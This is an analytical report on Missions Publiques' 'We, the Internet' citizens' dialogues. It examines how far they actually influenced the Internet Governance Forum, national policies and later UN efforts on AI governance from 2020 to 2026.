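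In its own account of the session, Missions Publiques wrote that all the panellists, from companies and governments alike, had said yes to citizens' dialogues as a normal part of decision-making. In their statements, only Walpen clearly did. Cerf and Kreye did not address the question, and Erlingsson expressed support only for the dialogues "so far". Kreye had stated an intention to use the results, which the organisers reported as a commitment. *The Global Citizens' Dialogue on Ai & the Metaverse* (2023), in which Missions Publiques sought new partners, still presented the remarks of Cerf and Walpen as endorsements.

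The Geneva Internet Platform and DiploFoundation's *#IGF2020* (2020) observed that the IGF "barely registers in the global public space" and that no news agency had reported on it that week. Missions Publiques held an informal follow-up at the forum on 12 November and invited people to an online event on 14 December, where it planned to hand the results to decision-makers.

### A game of "find the differences"

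Before the last set of results, Vergne showed the headings of the Options Paper beside those of the stakeholder dialogue's June recommendations and invited the audience to guess which was which. The two lists looked much alike. Vergne called this "one of the proofs" that informed discussion can be valuable for global governance.

The headings are weak evidence that one text drew on the other. Both texts responded to the same recommendation of the High-level Panel and the same three models, so both were likely to have headings on inclusion, coordination and funding anyway. The shared phrases in the body are much better evidence of a connection. The display also concerned the stakeholders of June, not the citizens. Because Vergne then moved directly to the citizens' views on governance, a listener could easily have concluded that ordinary citizens had shaped the Options Paper, although the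 citizens first met a month after the champions had delivered it.

### What the 87% can show

The 87% is the most useful figure for Missions Publiques, because it seems to show public demand for what the organisation provides. But the people who answered had all agreed to spend a day discussing the internet, and anyone who thought such events were a waste of time had little reason to answer. In Fiji, 84 of the 98 people who completed the entry questionnaire said they had come to exchange views with fellow citizens, and 43 wanted to get information to decision-makers.

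The organisers had told participants that their opinions mattered and had given them interesting company for the day before asking whether events like this one should become normal. It would be strange if most had said no. The wording of the question also left out costs and alternatives, such as spending the money on consumer groups or leaving the matter to parliaments. Vergne conceded at the 2021 forum that "there is a bias because they went through the process", but he still took the answer as a very clear message that citizens wanted to be involved.

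The participants' youth also makes it harder to generalise. Young people may be keener than older people on the internet or on taking part in politics outside elections, or less keen on a day of formal discussion. Without the answers broken down by age, nobody can tell whether an age-balanced group would have produced a higher or lower figure.

Missing answers matter less. The final dataset had 5,708 respondents, but each question drew only between 3,513 and 4,503 answers, according to Missions Publiques. If the 87.1% held in the final data, about 54% of all respondents would still have said yes even if this question had the fewest answers and everyone who skipped it would have said no. So a majority of the participants wanted more dialogues, but their views may differ from everyone else's.

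In Fiji, 230 people filled in a form but were not chosen. They had been about as willing to come as the participants, so asking them the same question would have given some idea of how much the day itself changed people's answers. Asking a random sample of the population would have shown how far the volunteers differed from other people. Without these comparisons, the 87% is good evidence that participants valued the experience, but very weak evidence of public demand.

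### How much government did citizens want?

In November 2020 Vergne spoke of "overwhelming support" for involving all actors in decisions about the internet. In April 2021 Tazi listed "National governments should be less involved" as one of the eight main recommendations. Both descriptions seem to be based on the same kind of question, in which participants judged separately whether each actor should be involved.

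Research and academia came top with 79%. National governments came second from the bottom, below regional organisations and ordinary citizens, but Vergne said in 2021 that no actor had fallen below 50%. So at least half of the participants wanted national governments involved. The low ranking does not show that participants wanted governments "less involved" than they already were.

The private sector ranked last. Tazi's summary does not recommend less involvement for companies, and it gives them the lead on technical tools for checking the quality of content. It also recommends that public bodies, which presumably include national governments, take a lead on digital literacy. Technology companies had seats on the project's advisory board, so the uneven treatment is unfortunate, although it could be careless drafting.

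The answers also varied with the question and the country. In Fiji, Prasad and colleagues found that 45.5% agreed that the national government should take care of the internet. When participants were asked who should shape online public debate in future, support for national and local government was lower, at around 30%, but still higher than for companies (24%), citizens themselves (17%) or regional organisations (13%).

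### Katowice, December 2021

Missions Publiques returned to the IGF in Katowice, Poland, with two sessions. The IGF's description of the town hall sets 2025 as the date by which citizens' dialogues should have an established place in internet governance. The year mattered because the forum's mandate was then due for renewal, which would be the easiest time to change its structure. Vergne told the town hall that 2025 was the "landing point" and that dialogues could be a normal part of internet governance by 2026.

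At the start, after trouble with the link, he counted three people in the room and three online. A few more joined later. The organisers' report to the Internet Governance Forum gives 41 registrations for the town hall and 77 participants for the other session, where Vergne had initially counted seven people in the room. Nobody from Google, Facebook or the German or Swiss government spoke at either session, and nobody brought up Walpen's proposal for annual dialogues.

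Those who did come were mostly people who might run or use a dialogue. An Australian campaigner for human rights online and a participant from Africa offered to become partners, and a library programme manager thought the results could help libraries plan their digital skills courses. Tazi reported that the partner in Benin was about to hold a new dialogue on data protection, and that another would follow in Burkina Faso the next day. These were signs that the method could spread without its founders. Securing a place in the forum's own procedures was a separate task, for which Vergne had a tight timetable. It called for a new worldwide round in 2023 or 2024 at the latest, with the subject already under discussion at the UN in 2023.

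## 2021 to 2026: what institutions took up

In 2023, Missions Publiques published a note to attract partners and money for a new worldwide round. Besides the claim about the Roadmap, it listed three "success stories of impact", from Rwanda, Pakistan and Namibia. Missions Publiques makes two more claims on its project page. One is that the 2018 pilots put the environment on the forum's agenda. The other is that the stakeholder dialogues of 2020 "fed the report on Digital Cooperation" of the High-level Panel. This cannot be right, because the panel published its report in June 2019. Missions Publiques probably meant the Options Paper.

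### How the environment reached the agenda

The forum added the environment to its 2020 programme. Before planning began, it asked people in the field whether to keep the three themes of 2019 (digital inclusion, data governance, and security and resilience) and what else to add. Civil society sent 46% of the responses and governments 7%, according to the slides for the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2020 First Open Consultations and MAG Meeting* (2020). The Multistakeholder Advisory Group then met in Geneva in January and chose inclusion, data and trust. The forum's summary of that meeting, *IGF 2020 First Open Consultations and Multistakeholder Advisory Group (MAG) Meeting* (2020), does not list the environment among the priorities.

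A second call, to check the choice of themes, drew 225 submissions, which the secretariat sorted by subject. The Advisory Group agreed that the community had "expressed strong support" for environmental issues and, according to the Internet Governance Forum, made the environment the fourth theme.

The immediate cause was therefore the second call. The pilots were already more than a year old in January 2020, and if they had persuaded the Advisory Group, the environment would probably have been on its list that month. Missions Publiques or one of its partners may have cited the pilots in one of the 225 submissions. That would be a small contribution, but the project page does not mention such a submission.

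### Rwanda, Pakistan and Namibia

Missions Publiques says its partnership in Rwanda contributed to a National Startup Act, meant to improve conditions for new companies, and played "a pivotal role" in shaping a national policy on AI. It does not give dates, name the ministry that received the results, or identify a passage in either text that the dialogues changed.

The dialogues seem an odd influence on the start-up law, since they mostly covered subjects such as disinformation and personal data, which have little to do with the business environment for start-ups. Perhaps the Rwandan partner got to know officials through the dialogues and then advised them on other matters, in which case the influence would be the partner's rather than the citizens'.

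AI is closer to what people discussed, but Missions Publiques sums up the worldwide results on AI in two recommendations. The first was to hold more dialogues, because participants doubted their own knowledge of the subject and suspected that governments and companies had the same problem. The second was to design AI governance that includes everyone and involves citizens. It is hard to see how these recommendations could have been pivotal to a national policy, unless the Rwandan participants went well beyond the others. A consultation record naming the partner, or drafts of the policy from before and after its contribution, would make the claim much stronger.

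The other two claims are more modest and easier to believe. In Pakistan, the minister responsible for technology attended a debate with 200 citizens and supported the idea of a large participatory process. In Namibia, the minister of information and communication technologies also attended a debate and publicly promised to consider the results in her political agenda. Ministers often attend such events, and a public promise is easy to check. But considering the results does not commit a minister to act on them, and Missions Publiques reports no later decision in either country.

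All three stories are about national governments, where influence is most likely because ministers can change policy, while the IGF can only discuss it.

### The round planned for 2024

The 2023 note grew out of a different project, a European Commission citizens' panel on virtual worlds that Missions Publiques had helped to design. The Commission planned to use the panel's recommendations in a policy paper that June, an advantage We, the Internet never had. Missions Publiques wanted to take the subject worldwide, using the metaverse as a "teaser" for harder questions about access, AI, sustainability and who governs the internet.

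The timetable began with pilots in five countries in October 2023. Missions Publiques would present the results at the IGF in Kyoto, which ran from 8 to 12 October. This left less than two weeks between the start of the pilots and the end of the forum. About 70 countries would follow in June 2024. From July 2024 the organisers would take the results to the UN's Summit of the Future, later IGFs and the World Economic Forum.

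The worldwide round almost certainly did not take place on that schedule. Around the time of the Summit, in September 2024, Missions Publiques held a side event near UN headquarters. In its invitation, *A Global Coalition for Inclusive AI Governance*, it promised the "core idea" of a new initiative and a timeline for 2024 and 2025, not results from 70 countries. The subject was now AI alone, without the metaverse. After the coalition's launch in February 2025, Elio Charbonnier and Vergne described their organisation's earlier work in Democracy Without Borders' *Coalition launched at AI Summit to advance citizens’ perspectives*. The only worldwide dialogue they cited was that of 2020, and they would hardly have left out a larger and more recent one.

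Neither text mentions the five pilots. The omission is weak evidence that they did not happen, because a short article could easily leave out five small workshops.

### The forum becomes permanent

Meanwhile, the UN carried out some of the Roadmap's proposals. In 2022 Guterres set up the IGF Leadership Panel, the nearest thing to the "strategic and empowered" body he had described two years earlier. It advises the forum, promotes its work and helps raise money. According to the panel's *Leadership Panel 2025 Report to the United Nations Secretary General* (2025), governments, companies, the technical community and civil society have two seats each, and there are two "at-large" members. Representatives of the host countries, the chair of the Advisory Group and the Secretary-General's technology envoy also belong.

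An at-large member could in principle speak for ordinary users, but the Panel does not connect those seats with citizens' dialogues. Its eleven main recommendations in 2025 included a special track for decision-makers at the annual meeting, but no such track for citizens.

The bigger opportunity was the renewal of the forum's mandate in 2025. The organisers had wanted dialogues to have an established place by that year. On 17 December, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution that made the forum permanent, with a secretariat in the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs and a promise of stable funding. The resolution welcomed the Leadership Panel, the forum's working groups and more than 170 national, regional and youth forums. It uses the word "citizens" once, in a paragraph about online government services.

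The General Assembly asked the forum to use "innovative, open, inclusive, transparent and agile collaboration methods". A government that still supports the Swiss idea of an annual citizens' panel could cite that phrase, and the forum could probably try one without a new resolution, but neither is required to act. The Assembly's next overall review is due in 2035.

The first reforms under the permanent mandate have addressed other matters. Experts met in New York in April 2026 and produced 68 recommendations. Wolfgang Kleinwächter, a veteran scholar of internet governance, summarised them in *Developments in the internet governance environment April to June 2026* (2026) for DENIC, the German domain name registry. The experts wanted longer-term planning, results that policy-makers could use, a "Government Dialogue" within the existing format, and stronger tracks for parliamentarians, judges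 and young people. Kleinwächter does not mention a track for citizens.

The forum also merged its expert groups into four policy networks, on AI, cybersecurity, digital inclusion and open infrastructure. The Advisory Group set up working groups on strategy and youth engagement. Its chair explained these changes in the Internet Governance Forum's *Words to action* (2026) and quoted the Assembly's request for innovative and inclusive methods. She took the request as a reason to bring the forum's existing bodies closer together, and did not mention deliberation by citizens.

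The 2026 meeting is due to take place in Nairobi from 14 to 18 December, so as of early December there is no outcome to assess. Anyone could propose a workshop until the end of July, and Missions Publiques has obtained sessions that way before. A session gives the organisers about an hour with whoever attends, as in Katowice, and the forum has no duty to respond to what they present.

### The coalition on AI

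By 2026, Kleinwächter observes, political summits were spending less and less time on internet governance and more on AI. Missions Publiques had also moved towards AI. Its partner in the new coalition is Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which specialises in deliberative polls. In these polls, researchers survey a representative sample, let participants discuss balanced material with one another and with experts, and then survey them again.

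The two organisations launched the Global Coalition for Inclusive AI Governance at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. They justified it partly by citing the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital policy. Missions Publiques' *A Coalition for Inclusive AI* quotes the Compact as calling for "bringing users closer to ensure their perspectives are taken into account", but those words are not in the Compact. Charbonnier and Vergne quote the passage as "including users to take their perspectives into account", so the misquotation may come from a translation from French. Missions Publiques also dates the Compact to August, although world leaders adopted it in September.

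The Compact did call for a global dialogue on AI governance, and this is the part the UN acted on. According to the United Nations, the General Assembly set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance by consensus on 26 August 2025. The Assembly's December resolution describes it as "involving Governments and all relevant stakeholders". Citizens' assemblies might count as relevant stakeholders, but the phrase does not require anyone to invite them. The misquotation makes this loose wording read almost like a UN request for the coalition's services.

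The coalition planned to involve 10,000 citizens from over 100 countries in 2025 and 2026, through local dialogues and a global deliberative poll. Missions Publiques had set almost the same target for 2020 and reached a little over half that number. Charbonnier and Vergne promised that the new participants would match their country's population in age, gender and education. That would correct the main weakness of the 2020 results, which came from a young and well-educated group of volunteers. But with an average of about 100 people per country, even a perfectly random sample would have a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points. The worldwide figures would be much more reliable than the national ones that ministers are likely to ask for.

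Missions Publiques reports support from the French, Swiss and British governments, more than 80 companies and civil society organisations, and about a dozen academic partners. Charbonnier and Vergne add that the UN has "already committed", but do not say to what. The École normale supérieure and Yale University organised the first activity, an assembly of about 70 students, for the Paris summit.

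In March 2026 Vergne presented the coalition at a workshop alongside We, the Internet. As of early December, the coalition does not appear to have published results from its main cycle of 10,000 citizens, though the planned period has a few weeks left. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab has meanwhile continued its own work with AI companies. Its Industry-Wide Forum, which is separate from the coalition's plan, lets members of the public deliberate about AI agents. Alice Siu, the lab's associate director, said in an article for the lab that more companies were joining in 2026.

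Another organisation has since run an online dialogue of about the same size as the 2020 one. The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* draws on seven rounds with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries, who answer through an AI-enabled interface every other month. Mathieu's objection that web platforms exclude people who are offline still applies, since about a quarter of the world's people do not use the internet. But a method that can be repeated every two months is easier to fit into a policy timetable than one that needs partners to bring people together in person in 100 countries.

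### The Citizens' Track

In March 2026, Connected by Data, which works on the public's say over data and AI, and the ISWE Foundation held the first workshop of a separate campaign aimed at institutions. More than 50 people attended the online event, held in partnership with the Swiss foreign ministry. The campaign wanted a "citizens' track" beside the new UN Dialogue, modelled on one that campaigners had launched at the COP30 climate conference in 2025. The climate track runs annually alongside the UN negotiations, and its organisers measure their impact partly by what institutions do afterwards. We, the Internet would have benefited from a similar record of what institutions did, because its organisers mostly reported what officials had said.

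According to Connected by Data's *How can the voices of affected communities be placed more central* (2026), some participants worried that multistakeholder processes often give power to people with money and specialised knowledge. Others disliked the word "citizen" because it can exclude immigrants and refugees. The word would fit the people in the Rohingya camp poorly. Some also distrusted the UN itself, and there were reports that organisers had censored critical speeches at an earlier UN event on AI.

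The campaign's white paper appeared on 6 July 2026, the day the first Dialogue opened in Geneva. Tim Davies of Connected by Data, one of its writers, summarises the main request in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*: the bodies that govern AI should create "docking points", where they would "hear, consider and engage with" the results of public deliberations. This would give citizens less power than a vote, but it would oblige the institutions to do so. Officials in Berlin and at the online forum had no such obligation, and could praise the citizens' results without doing anything more.

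The Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* cites the co-chairs' figure of 2,200 participants from over 100 countries. The campaign launched its track on the second day of the Dialogue, at a round table in the Geneva Graduate Institute. Connected by Data (2026) lists twelve co-organisers, which include neither a UN body nor Missions Publiques, but the website of the Citizens' Track on AI names Missions Publiques and its coalition as supporters.

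At the end of July the campaign published recommendations for the next Dialogue, with practical steps to "support and facilitate" a citizens' track. This suggests that the first Dialogue had not given such a track a formal place. In September the campaign turned to a toolkit for community assemblies. It also planned workshops online, in San Francisco, and at the Washington building of Arizona State University, the American partner of We, the Internet.

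The second Dialogue will take place in New York in 2027, in May according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* or in June according to Kleinwächter. New co-chairs were already planning it in November 2026, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), so the campaign has several months to persuade them to give it a place. The value of a place is uncertain, because a White House official has dismissed the Dialogue as a "bureaucratic monster" and the General Assembly will decide in autumn 2027 whether and how to continue it.
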